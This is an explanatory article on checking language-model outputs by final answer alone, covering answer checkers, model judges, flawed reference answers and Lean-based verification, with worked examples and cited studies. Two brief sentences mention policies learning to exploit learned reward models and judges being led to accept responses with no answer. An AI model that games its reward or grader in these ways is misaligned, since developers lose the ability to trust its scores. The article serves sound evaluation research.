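# Supervising language models by automated checks of their final answers

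## What it means to check an outcome

Most current large language models write out some working before they give an answer. Outcome checking means judging that output by its end result alone, using an automatic procedure instead of a human reader. The procedure might compare the answer to a maths problem with an answer key, run generated code against a set of tests, or pass a formal proof to proof-checking software. Developers use such checks to grade models, to pick the best of several attempts and, on a very large scale since 2025, to train models.

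The *outcome* is the part of the output that the check examines: a final answer, a verdict such as "this claim is false", a finished program or proof, or the state that an action leads to. The *reasoning trace* is the text that the model writes before its final answer, which readers often split into steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) counts the final answer as the last step of the trace, but separating the two makes it easier to see what a check leaves out.

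A *verifier* is any automatic procedure, from a ten-line script to another language model, that accepts, rejects or scores an output. Many verifiers compare the model's answer with a *reference answer*, which someone believes is correct but which may be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16 of the 99 physics questions it examined from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

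### One problem, four solutions

Suppose a verifier checks four solutions to the exercise "Write 16/64 as a fraction in lowest terms", which has the reference answer 1/4. The verifier extracts the final answer from each solution, converts it to a number and accepts it if that number equals 0.25. It cannot parse words.

| Solution | Working | Final answer | Answer correct? | Reasoning valid? | Verdict |
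|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Divides both numbers by 16 | 1/4 | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| B | Crosses out the 6 in each number | 1/4 | Yes | No | Accept |
| C | Divides both numbers by 8 and stops | 2/8 | No, 2/8 reduces further | Valid but unfinished | Accept |
| D | Divides both numbers by 16 | "one quarter" | Yes | Yes | Reject |

C is a *false positive*, an incorrect outcome that the verifier accepts. D is a *false negative*, a correct outcome that the verifier rejects. False negatives are common in real checkers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, gives the example of "1/2" and "0.5", which a checker that matches strings of characters may treat as different answers. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) gives the example of "2 hours" and "120 minutes".

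The false positive rate is the share of incorrect outcomes that the verifier accepts (here one out of one). The false negative rate is the share of correct outcomes that it rejects (here one out of three). People usually want to know a third figure, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which also depends on how good the model is. Suppose a verifier has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10%. If a weak model gets 100 problems right out of 1,000, the verifier accepts 90 correct answers and 45 incorrect ones, so a third of the accepted answers are wrong. If a strong model gets 900 right, the same verifier accepts 810 correct answers and 5 incorrect ones.

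The verifier was right to accept B, because its only job was to check the answer, and 1/4 is correct. B is a *correct answer with flawed reasoning*. A better checker would fix the other two cases, rejecting C by testing for common factors and accepting D by recognizing number words, but even a perfect answer checker would accept B.

The literature uses the term "false positive" inconsistently. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) both use it for solutions like B. Gupta and Joshi point out that the label depends on what the designer wants to reward. B is a false positive if the target is valid reasoning, but not if the target is a correct final answer, which is the usual choice. Reserving the term for C is more useful because B and C need different remedies. Improving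 the checker does nothing about B, which requires a person or an automated system to examine the steps.

### Why B's success does not carry over

B's answer is right, but anyone who relies on a solver also cares whether it gets the next problem right. B's method turns 12/24 into 1/4, when the right answer is 1/2.

B's method fails on 12/24, as it does on most fractions of the same form. Write the fraction as (10a + b)/(10b + c), where b is the digit that B crosses out, leaving a/c. Crossing out b preserves the value only if 10ab = c(9a + b). For 16/64 both sides equal 60, but for 12/24 they equal 20 and 44. There are 360 fractions of this form that are smaller than 1 and contain no zeros, and the method preserves the value of four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. Weisstein's *Anomalous Cancellation*, an entry in the online encyclopedia MathWorld, lists the same four as the only such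 fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators. The method turns 49/98 into 4/8, which the numerical checker would accept, as it accepted C, even though 4/8 is not in lowest terms. A test consisting only of 16/64 would therefore give full marks to a method that correctly reduces just 3 of the 360 fractions to lowest terms.

Human readers can also overlook an invalid step when the answer is correct. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger, in a foreword to Ekhad (2017), *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations*, retells a story from the writer Haim Shapira. Shapira was teaching probability to engineering students when he reached 16/64 and cancelled the sixes, which gives the correct value, 1/4. Nobody in the class remarked on it for more than a minute and a half.

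The correctness of a solution's answer is separate from the validity of its reasoning. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) sorts model solutions by both, into "near ideal", "near-miss" (sound reasoning, wrong answer), "lucky guess" (flawed reasoning, correct answer) and "fully bad". Lucky guesses received about the same reward as near-ideal solutions, and near-misses about the same as fully bad ones. This is unavoidable when the reward depends only on the final answer. More surprisingly, the scores from two reward models built to assess individual steps also tracked the answer much more closely than the reasoning.

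### Four uses of a verdict

The harm from a wrong verdict depends on how the verdict is used. Verdicts have four main uses, and only some of them require the reference answer at the time of use.

1. Accepting or rejecting an answer. This is how an examiner grades a benchmark, or how a developer filters a pile of generated solutions. An answer checker needs the reference answer on the spot. A test suite or a proof checker doesn't, but somebody must already have written the tests or the formal statement.
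2. Choosing among candidate solutions, also called reranking or best-of-N. The model produces N solutions to one problem and the system returns the one with the highest score. This needs no reference answer at the time of use (anyone who had one could skip the ranking). The score usually comes from a trained model. Cobbe and colleagues, for example, ranked 100 solutions to each test problem this way.
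3. Training a reward model. Developers check many solutions against reference answers, label each one correct or incorrect, and train a second model to predict the label from the whole solution. They need the reference answers for the labelling. The finished model, an *outcome reward model*, works without them and can do the ranking in use 2.
4. Rewarding a policy, "policy" being the name for the model in training. In reinforcement learning the policy attempts a problem, receives a reward if the verifier accepts the outcome, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like the ones that earned a reward. With an answer checker, this takes a reference answer for every training problem, though not once training is over. The usual name is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, a term that Gupta and Joshi trace to *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for training language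 models.

In grading, accepting B only gives one solution a mark it arguably didn't earn. In training, it also affects what a model learns. A reward model that learns from the checker in the example is trained with A, B and C labelled "correct" and D labelled "incorrect". Rewarding a policy for B makes it slightly more likely to cancel digits, and it may then do so on 12/24. Whether it does depends on the other training problems. If they include 12/24 with the reference answer 1/2, the checker would reject the result of cancelling digits.

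### Why outcome checks became common

The main reason is cost. Lightman and colleagues wanted to compare supervision of outcomes with supervision of steps on MATH, a set of competition problems. The outcome labels required no people, because a program can check the answer to every problem in the set. They saw no simple way to automate the step labels, so they hired human labellers, who produced 800,000 of them covering 75,000 solutions. In an earlier, smaller study, Uesato and colleagues discarded about a fifth of their human annotations because annotators disagreed too much or had flagged the problems as ambiguous, which left 1,560 annotated solutions.

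*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning. The first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps with 512 outputs per step, which makes about 5.3 million outputs to check. That is about seventy times the number of solutions that Lightman's labellers went through, and a single output could run to tens of thousands of words, so no team of readers could have kept up.

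Another reason DeepSeek did not score the reasoning was that its developers suspected human ideas of good reasoning would keep the model from finding better ones. The reward covered only the correctness of the final result and a simple formatting rule. The developers also avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen policies learn to exploit them. During training, the model's average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is a serious argument for outcome checks, because the model got much better at reaching right answers without being told how.

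In early comparisons, outcome checks did not seem to reduce accuracy much. Uesato and colleagues found that a model trained only on whether its final answers were correct got 23.5% of grade-school word problems wrong, compared with 22.3% for a model trained to imitate human-written solutions.

Automated checking still requires human work to produce the answer key or test suite. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that human influence remains in the target attached to each task, but nobody has to inspect each response. People create the key once and can then use it on any number of outputs. This method fails where no key can exist, as in creative writing or open-ended questions with several good answers. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei offers the rule of thumb that the easier a task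 is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If Wei is right, progress will favour tasks with checkable outcomes, whether or not they are the tasks that matter most.

Checking only the final answer gives a single yes or no for the whole trace, even one with several hundred steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such outcome rewards as easy to obtain and scalable but sparse, since they don't show which step led to success or failure.

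### Two questions to ask of any check

Anyone who sets up or relies on an outcome check should ask how often it is wrong and, when it is right, what its result shows about the model's reasoning.

Wrong verdicts, as in cases C and D, can come from a faulty reference answer, the program that extracts the answer, or the comparison itself. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while test suites tend to let faulty programs through. Marking a sample by hand gives an estimate of how often the checker is wrong. The sample must include both accepted and rejected outputs, because every false negative is among the rejects, which people seldom examine.

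A correct answer is much stronger evidence of sound reasoning in some tasks than in others. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares competition mathematics with a task in which the model must pick the better of two replies and explain its choice. In mathematics, mismatches between answer and reasoning were extremely rare. The paper attributes this to the large number of possible answers, which makes it hard to reach the right one through flawed reasoning. In the two-way choice, where random guessing would be right half the time, models frequently picked the right reply but gave a flawed explanation.

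Even when the answer space is large, a model can reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions by three frontier models to 79 of the hard physics questions, excluding multiple-choice items to make guessing less likely. The final answer was correct in 154 solutions, and 24 of those, about 16%, contained a reasoning error. The contrast with the mathematics result is probably due partly to the difficulty of the questions and partly to the stricter standard, since Yeadon and colleagues counted any false claim in the trace as an error, whether or not the answer depended on it.

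Reasoning was also harder to mark than final answers. Physicists marked most of the solutions, and two language models, debating each other, independently marked all of them. On the solutions that the physicists had marked, they and the models agreed on whether the final answer was correct 95.6% of the time, and on whether the reasoning contained an error 79.3% of the time.

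## Comparing a final answer with a reference answer

Most answer checkers for mathematics and science are short programs that find the final answer in the model's output, tidy it up, and compare it with the reference answer. Any of these stages can cause a correct answer to be rejected, and the comparison can also accept a wrong answer.

### From raw output to verdict

The prompt specifies where the model should put its final answer. In mathematics, this is usually inside `\boxed{}`, a command in the typesetting language LaTeX that draws a box around an expression. A strict checker gives no credit for a correct answer outside the box.

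The program then extracts whatever is in the box. A long trace may contain several boxes, so the designer needs a rule for choosing among them. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the last one. Its benchmark contains 3,989 model responses to questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and human experts labelled each response as matching the reference answer or not. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding from *Tulu 3* that extraction alone can shift scores on the MATH problems by up to 10 points.

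The next step, normalization, removes differences that don't affect the answer's meaning, such as spaces, a full stop after the answer, or the choice between `\frac` and `\dfrac`, two LaTeX commands that print the same fraction at different sizes.

The program can now test whether the two answers are equivalent. A string test accepts only answers that match character for character. A numeric test accepts answers whose numerical values are close enough. A symbolic test uses algebra software to check whether two expressions are always equal, so it can match (1 − p²)/3 with (−p² + 1)/3. Some checkers run all three tests in turn and accept the answer if any of them succeeds.

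The numeric test needs a tolerance, and a poorly chosen one accepts wrong answers. A common rule accepts an answer x against a reference r if |x − r| ≤ 0.0001 × |r|. This lets 0.33333 match 1/3, as it should, but it also accepts any whole number that is off by one when r is at least 10,000. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, gave a checker with this tolerance 1,287 answers that were off by one. Among those it could parse, it rejected every one with a reference below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 up. Exact equality is the safer test for whole numbers, because counting problems often have large whole-number answers and off-by-one mistakes are typical of such problems.

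The designer also has to decide what happens when the program can't read an answer or runs out of time comparing it. The same checker in Xin's audit returned no verdict on 12.7% of the correct answers it received and accepted the rest. Its rate of wrongly rejecting correct answers is therefore 12.7% if a missing verdict counts as a rejection, and zero if those cases are left out. Counting missing verdicts as rejections can also make a checker look better than it is, because one that crashes on every incorrect answer appears to have rejected them all. It is better to log "no verdict" as a third result, and then either treat it as a rejection or pass the answer to a slower checker or a person.

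### The four solutions again

The previous section's exercise was to write 16/64 in lowest terms, and the reference answer was 1/4. Here is how a plain string checker and a symbolic checker handle the four solutions.

| Solution | Final answer | Answer correct? | String checker | Symbolic checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | Yes | Accept | Accept |
| B (cancelled the sixes) | 1/4 | Yes | Accept | Accept |
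| C | 2/8 | No | Reject | Accept: false positive |
| D | "one quarter" | Yes | Reject: false negative | No verdict |

If the designer treats "no verdict" as a rejection, the symbolic checker makes two errors and the string checker makes one. The string checker does better because the exercise requires an answer in a particular form, which algebra software ignores. But if the answer key contains `\frac{1}{4}` instead of 1/4, the string checker rejects all four solutions, while the symbolic checker's verdicts stay the same.

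Real checkers also differ on C. Xin tested 2,062 unreduced fractions against their reduced forms. The default configuration of Math-Verify, Hugging Face's widely used open-source checker, accepted all of them, while a string checker from the DeepSeek-Math project rejected all of them. Neither policy is right for every question, since 2/8 is an acceptable answer to a probability question but a wrong answer to "reduce this fraction". A program given only the two answers can't distinguish these cases. The remedy is to keep the symbolic comparison and add a separate test of form for questions that require a particular form.

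### How often rule checkers are wrong

Studies of checkers usually report precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, so a recall of 0.90 means a false negative rate of 10%.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular rule checkers on answers from a strong open reasoning model. The questions came from four mathematics datasets and one general science dataset. OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled the answers, and on a sample of 1,000 its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

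| Rule checker | Precision, mathematics | Average recall, mathematics | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

An answer that passes one of these checkers is almost certainly equivalent to the reference, but one that fails may well be correct. On the science questions, two of the three checkers rejected more than half of the correct answers. In one mathematical example, the reference was 𝜋/4 and the model answered 45°. In another, the reference was the symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 items from n, and the model wrote out the formula, n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24.

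Huang and colleagues also found that recall fell as the models producing the answers got stronger. They think this is because only the stronger models get the harder questions right, and the rules handle the answers to those questions badly. If so, a checker that worked well on one model may do worse on a stronger one without anyone noticing.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 responses that a rule checker had rejected, all from one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and found that 38.5% were in fact correct. They counted a response as correct only if two other language models both labelled it correct. They then checked 200 of the responses counted as correct by hand and confirmed 199.

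That 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, so it isn't a false negative rate. The previous section's verifier wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. For the weak model, which gets 100 problems out of 1,000 right, it rejects 10 correct answers and 855 incorrect ones, so about 1% of the rejected answers are correct. For the strong model, which gets 900 right, the same verifier rejects 90 correct answers and 95 incorrect ones, so nearly half of the rejected answers are correct.

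The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference. In one case, the model answered "odd" and the reference was "Any odd number of participants". The next most common cause was formatting, followed by notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other. Some cases are debatable, since Xu and colleagues list 85.71 as a valid match for 600/7 and 1.3% for 1.27%, and a teacher who had asked for an exact value might not accept these.

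The mathematics datasets behind these averages consist largely of questions with simple answers. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) instead tested three rule checkers on 250 problems that Xu's team had picked because their answers are hard to verify. The checkers accepted 10.1%, 38.6% and 68.4% of the correct answers.

Checkers reject many answers for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Xin's audit paired reference answers with rewrites that could not change their meaning, so any rejection had to be an error and the audit needed no human labels. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them, both settings of the Math-Verify library, disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. In the default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. For example, the checker would accept an expression but reject the same expression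 with a full stop at the end.

These percentages show that a benchmark score depends on settings that researchers seldom report, and that a few lines of code can fix part of the problem. They don't estimate how many correct answers a checker rejects in practice, because models produce stray full stops less often than Xin's test did. That probably explains why Math-Verify did better on the real outputs in Huang's study.

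### When the reference answer is wrong

A better comparison method doesn't help if the reference answer is wrong, because the checker will still reject every correct response to that question and accept any response that repeats the mistake. An incomplete reference answer, which lists one of several valid answers, produces only false negatives.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found correct answers in a dataset meant to contain only wrong ones. Other researchers had built it from a model's supposedly incorrect solutions to test how well a model could learn from bad labels. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the answers and found that 8 were right. They then asked GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, compared the dataset's answers with these lists, and had a second model look for equivalent forms that the comparison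 had missed. As a result, they removed 16.4% of the dataset. The original answer key was incomplete for 9.0% of the problems.

Answer keys can have much higher error rates than this when the answers are complicated. Zhu and Kang also took 600 items from BIRD, a dataset of questions to be turned into database queries. One author proposed corrections and another checked them, and they corrected 372 items, or 62%. BIRD already had a reputation for errors, so this rate can't be taken as typical of other datasets, but BIRD is widely used. Keys written by experts can also contain errors, as the faulty official answers to hard physics questions in the previous section show.

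An inexpensive way to find reference answers that may be wrong is to look for problems on which a strong model repeatedly gives the same answer and it doesn't match the reference. Models can also repeat a mistake, so a person still has to check which answer is correct.

### A language model as judge

A developer can avoid writing more rules by giving a language model the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, and asking whether the two answers match. The model only has to recognize equivalent answers, such as "sodium chloride" and "NaCl", not solve the problem. Rules would need a very long list to cover such equivalents.

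Judges recover many correct answers that rules miss. Huang's team ran several judges on the answers that Math-Verify had rejected. A general reasoning model with 7 billion parameters recovered 59% of the correct ones, and 79% of the answers it accepted were correct. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained specifically for checking, recovered 86%, and 90% of the answers it accepted were correct. xVerify is a family of small models trained to give a verdict without writing out reasoning. On the four sciences in *VerifyBench*, its best version agreed with the human labels 89% of the time overall and 96% of the time in chemistry. Li and colleagues found that trained judges tended to miss valid variants of the reference answer, while general models recognized more of them but were more likely to accept wrong answers.

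Accepting wrong answers is the main risk. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues compared a rule checker with a model judge on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The rule checker accepted no incorrect answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. The model judge accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. MATH answers are mostly short and regular, which suits rule checkers. The case for a model judge is stronger in subjects like general science, where the three rule checkers in Huang's study rejected between 42% and 65% of correct answers.

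Some judges reject correct answers more often than they accept incorrect ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of incorrect answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. On the hard-to-verify problems, Tao and colleagues found that the same model accepted 46.4% of incorrect answers at a low score threshold and 18.1% at a high one. The wrong answers in the first test were artificial corruptions, which may have been easier to spot than a model's own mistakes. A judge's error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the threshold and the source of the wrong answers. In work on CompassVerifier, another trained judge, answers on which judges disagreed were mostly incorrect, so disagreement is a reason to reject an answer.

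Judges can also be led to accept responses that contain no answer, which matters most when their verdicts are used to train a model.

Huang's team prompted their untrained judges with only the two answers, not the question, because small models tended to overthink. A judge that sees only "1/4" and "2/8" will reasonably call them equal and repeat the symbolic checker's mistake on solution C. Judges also sometimes fail to return a verdict, especially if the developer allows them only a few words of output, so the developer needs a "no verdict" category.

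### Asking the judge only after a rejection

Since rules rarely accept a wrong answer, many developers check answers with rules first and use a model to recheck only the ones the rules reject. *TinyV* does this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 159,000 examples, half of them correct answers and half incorrect. Using it adds about 6% to training time.

Suppose the rule checker has false positive rate f and false negative rate n, and the judge has rates F and N on the answers that reach it. The hybrid rejects a correct answer only if both reject it, so its false negative rate is n × N. It accepts an incorrect answer if either accepts it, so its false positive rate is f + (1 − f) × F.

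With the MATH-500 figures, the hybrid lowers the false negative rate from 10.4% to about 1.7% if the judge does as well on the answers the rule rejects as it does overall. It may not, since these are the awkward cases. The false positive rate rises from zero to 33.6%. Applying the rule first does not prevent this, because every incorrect answer that the rule rejects goes to the judge.

With a good judge, the gain in recall is worth the loss in precision. On Skywork-OR1, the dataset where rules did worst in Huang's mathematical tests, adding the best trained judge to Math-Verify raised recall from 0.88 to 0.98 and lowered precision only from 0.99 to 0.98. With an untrained model of similar size, recall rose to 0.92 and precision fell to 0.95. Applying the rule first also helps when a judge overthinks easy answers and rejects them. One small reasoning model accepted only 78% of correct MATH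 answers by itself, but 98% were accepted when it was combined with the rule.

Precision can make a judge look better than it is, because precision stays high whenever most of the answers are right. The false positive rate doesn't have this problem, but developers often leave it out. Gupta and Joshi note that *TinyV* doesn't report one for its judge.

### Measuring a checker on one's own outputs

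Published error rates come from other people's models, questions and settings, so anyone who relies on a checker should measure its error rate in their own setup. A few hundred labeled answers are enough to start.

1. Write down the checker's name, version and extraction settings, and then freeze them.
2. Run the checker on the answer key itself. Compare each reference answer with an exact copy, with harmless rewrites (an added space, a full stop, `\dfrac` for `\frac`) and with near misses, such as the same number plus one. This needs no labelling and will expose the most basic faults.
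3. Collect outputs from the model in question and split them into accepted, rejected and no verdict. Draw a random sample from each group.
4. Have two people label the samples without seeing the verdicts. They need the question as well as the reference answer, and should solve some of the problems themselves to catch errors in the key. They also need a rule for a response that derives the right result and then writes down a different one. Li and colleagues mark it wrong.
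5. Scale the sample results back up to the size of each group before working out the error rates.

The last step is easy to get wrong because the error rates can differ from the percentages that the labellers see. Suppose a checker accepts 700 outputs and rejects 300, and people label 200 from each group, finding that 2 of the accepted answers are wrong (1%) and 50 of the rejected answers are correct (25%). Applying these percentages to the full groups gives 7 false positives and 75 false negatives. There are 693 + 75 = 768 correct answers, so the false negative rate is 75/768, or about 10%. There are 7 + 225 = 232 incorrect answers, so the false positive rate is 7/232, or about 3%.

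A small sample can miss errors. Zhu and Kang found no mistakes in their final sample of 100 verdicts from their model judge, but the true error rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. The measurement also needs repeating whenever the model or the mix of questions changes.

### What a perfect match leaves out

None of this work on the checker or the key changes the verdict on solution B, because the comparison uses only the final answer and the reference answer, and the cancelled sixes appear in neither. A judge that reads the whole trace could in principle notice them, but if it is instructed to decide whether the answer matches the reference, it should still accept B.

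## Checking an answer with a theorem prover

The answer checkers in the previous section all need a reference answer. A theorem prover can check the answer to a mathematics problem without one, because it works from the problem itself. It accepts only formal statements, so a language model usually translates the problem and the answer from ordinary language first, a step called *autoformalisation*. If the model mistranslates the problem, a wrong answer can have a valid proof.

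Most current work uses Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program at its core, the *kernel*, checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. Isabelle, an older system, works similarly. Language models could translate 25.3% of competition problems perfectly into Isabelle, according to *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022).

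### From an answer to a proof

*Don't Trust* (Zhou, Staats and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of the whole procedure. One of its problems is to find the number of dromedaries in a herd of two-humped camels and one-humped dromedaries that has 180 heads and 304 humps. Suppose a model answers 56.

1. Translate. A language model turns the question and the answer into a single claim, because a prover needs something to prove. Here the claim is that if c + d = 180 and 2c + d = 304, then d = 56.
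2. Type-check. Lean or Isabelle checks that the claim is well formed, meaning that every symbol is defined and the parts fit together. The claim d = "fifty-six" would fail, because it equates a number with a piece of text. The claim d = 57 would pass.
3. Search for a proof. A separate program, the prover, tries to find one. In recent systems this is often a language model trained to write proofs.
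4. Check the proof. The kernel goes through it and accepts or rejects it.

A claim that passes the type-check is well formed but may be false. An accepted proof shows that the claim is true as written, but the claim may not be faithful to what the problem asked. In the herd example, faithfulness depends on the two equations, which the language model wrote and the kernel takes as given.

A prover may fail to find a proof because the answer is wrong, because the translation made a true claim unprovable, or because the prover isn't good enough. Asking the prover to prove the opposite claim, here that d is not 56, can help. If it succeeds, the answer is wrong under that translation. Otherwise the result is "no verdict", a category that answer checkers also need.

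### Three translations of 16/64

The simple exercise "Write 16/64 as a fraction in lowest terms" shows how a translation can go wrong. Each of these Lean theorems has a valid proof. The `norm_num` command at the end of each does the arithmetic.

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem rationals : (16 : ℚ) / 64 = 2 / 8 := by norm_num

theorem naturals : (16 : ℕ) / 64 = 1 / 5 := by norm_num

theorem lowest_terms :
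    (16 : ℚ) / 64 = 1 / 4 ∧ Nat.Coprime 1 4 := by norm_num
```

The first theorem is about rational numbers (ℚ), the ordinary fractions. It is true because 16/64 and 2/8 are the same number, but the translation omits the requirement that the answer be in lowest terms.

The second theorem is about natural numbers (ℕ), the whole numbers from zero up. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 16/64 and 1/5 are both 0, and the theorem reduces to 0 = 0. This mistake is easy to make because Lean treats plain numerals as natural numbers unless something in the statement indicates otherwise. A translator that writes `16 / 64 = 1 / 5` without naming a type gets this version.

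The third adds the missing condition that the numerator and denominator have no common factor. The table shows the result of putting each answer into each kind of statement. All nine statements are well formed.

| Final answer | Rational numbers | Natural numbers | Rational numbers, no common factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 (solutions A and B) | Provable | Provable | Provable |
| 2/8 (solution C) | Provable | Provable | False |
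| 1/5 (a wrong value) | False | Provable | False |

Solution D, whose final answer was "one quarter", does better here than it did with the rule checkers, because a language model doing the translation should easily convert that to 1/4.

In word problems, the translation can contain most of the reasoning. *FANS* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of Sam, who carries a leaking bucket with 2 gallons of milk for 3 miles. After each mile, 2/3 of the milk from the start of that mile is left. The translator wrote, in effect, that 2 × (2/3)³ = 16/27. This translation is right, but it had already done the hard part, which was seeing that the losses multiply, and left only arithmetic to prove. If the translator had misread the problem and subtracted 2/3 of a gallon per mile, the claim would have been 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0, and the kernel would have accepted a proof of it even though 0 is the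 wrong answer to the problem.

### Using proofs to choose an answer

Zhou's team used proofs to improve on majority voting, which takes the most common answer among many attempts. They sampled 64 solutions to each problem from Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text, and translated each solution into a formal statement ten times. They kept a solution if any of its ten translations led to a proof, then took the most common answer among the solutions they kept. If they kept none, they used the majority vote among all 64.

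Across five sets of school and competition problems, majority voting solved 61.5% on average. Voting only among the proved solutions raised the average to 65.0%. Using GPT-3.5, a better translator, to write the formal statements raised it to 68.2%, a gain almost as large.

Making ten attempts at each translation means that one bad translation need not stop a correct answer from being proved, but it also gives a wrong answer ten chances to be proved. If each attempt had a 2% chance of turning a wrong answer into something provable, and the attempts were independent, the chance over ten attempts would be about 18%. Zhou and colleagues therefore applied two filters to the translated statements. The first replaced the conclusion with "false" and ran the prover on the result. If the proof succeeds, the statement's assumptions contradict each other (for example, x > 0 and x < 0), so anything can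 be proved from them. The second asked the language model whether its translation was faithful. Both filters helped a little. Without the second, the share of prealgebra problems solved fell from 61.0% to 58.4%.

Some mistranslations are hard for either filter to catch. For example, one statement expressed 1 − 2 + 3 in natural numbers, which have no negatives, so 1 − 2 became 0 and the total was 3 instead of 2.

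FANS moved the method to Lean and trained a translator on about 162,000 pairs of ordinary-language and formal statements. It also combined proofs with the scores of a reward model. Yao and colleagues report relative improvements of up to 1.91% on MATH-500 and 8.33% on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, over choosing answers by reward model alone. These improvements amount to 6 more problems solved out of 500 and 1 more out of 40. With their strongest solver, the system solved 5 more problems on MATH-500 and no additional ones on AMC23.

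Yao and colleagues name a high false positive rate as a major limitation. Their translator sometimes turned "solve this equation" into a claim that is true whatever the answer, as with 16/64 in natural numbers. To limit the effect of these errors, they used the ordinary vote instead of the proofs whenever too few proved solutions supported the winning answer.

### BASE and the solver's first answer

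Translating every candidate separately takes a lot of compute, and most of the work is repeated because the statements for one problem differ only in the answer. *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest* (Feng and Shi, 2026) reduces this repetition with a system called BASE. It prompts a solver for eight different answers, ranked by confidence, and translates the question together with the top answer. If the result doesn't type-check, BASE tries the next answer, and so on until one does. It then swaps the other seven answers into that statement, often by simply replacing text. When the answer is written differently in Lean, as when `3\sqrt{13}` becomes `3 * Real.sqrt 13`, a second model called LeanScribe finds the part to change and writes a short function to convert the other answers.

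Feng and Shi tested BASE with three solvers on four benchmarks: MATH-500, 566 olympiad problems, 83 problems from the American AMC 12 competition and the 30 problems of AIME 2024. BASE needed an average of 1.2 to 1.7 translations per problem, instead of eight. It was more accurate than separate translation in all twelve combinations of solver and benchmark, by 0.7 to 23.3 percentage points.

BASE does reduce cost, but its gain in accuracy is harder to interpret. It returns the highest-ranked answer whose statement type-checks, without using proofs to select it, and a type-check shows only that a statement is well formed. If the top answer's translation type-checks, BASE returns that answer regardless of the other seven. If the translation fails, BASE later swaps the top answer into a statement that worked and checks it again. If nothing type-checks, it returns the top answer anyway. BASE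 therefore replaces the solver's first choice only when that answer fails both ways and a lower-ranked one succeeds.

In some of the tests, it must be uncommon for BASE to return an answer other than the solver's first. On MATH-500 with Gemini 3 Pro as the solver, BASE needed an average of 1.23 translations to get one that type-checked. The translation of the solver's first answer must therefore have type-checked on at least 77% of the problems, and on all of those BASE returned that answer.

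Type-checking also does little to weed out wrong answers. In the same test, 87.9% of all candidate statements type-checked. If the eight answers are really different, at most one is right, so at least 86% of the wrong ones must have passed. For one problem, the right answer was {−2, 1} and a wrong candidate was {−1, 1}. Both are sets of two integers, so either fits into the same statement.

Feng and Shi don't report the obvious comparison, which is to take the solver's first answer without translating anything. Their baseline translates each answer separately and throws out many right answers because the translations fail. On AIME 2024 with Gemini, the right answer's statement type-checked in only 66.7% of cases, against 100% under BASE. The most likely explanation for BASE's higher accuracy is that it discards the solver's first answer less often. Feng and Shi credit the shared statement.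 They found that a randomly chosen working statement did almost as well as the first one (45.6% against 47.1%, with separate translation at 39.3%), which fits either explanation.

Another version required proofs, with one attempt at each statement. Accuracy fell to between about 4% and 31%, mostly because the prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with 7 billion parameters, failed to prove correct statements. More worryingly, about 7% of wrong answers received a complete proof. With seven wrong answers per problem, that is about one proved wrong answer for every two problems. Even on MATH-500, where the prover did best, it proved the right answer on only 31.4% of problems with Gemini's candidates. A single proof from this pipeline is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right.

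When a system checks all eight answers by editing one shared translation, any mistake in that translation affects all of them, whereas a system that translates each answer separately may get one wrong and the others right. For example, if the shared statement for 16/64 is about natural numbers, then 1/4, 2/8 and 1/5 are all provable.

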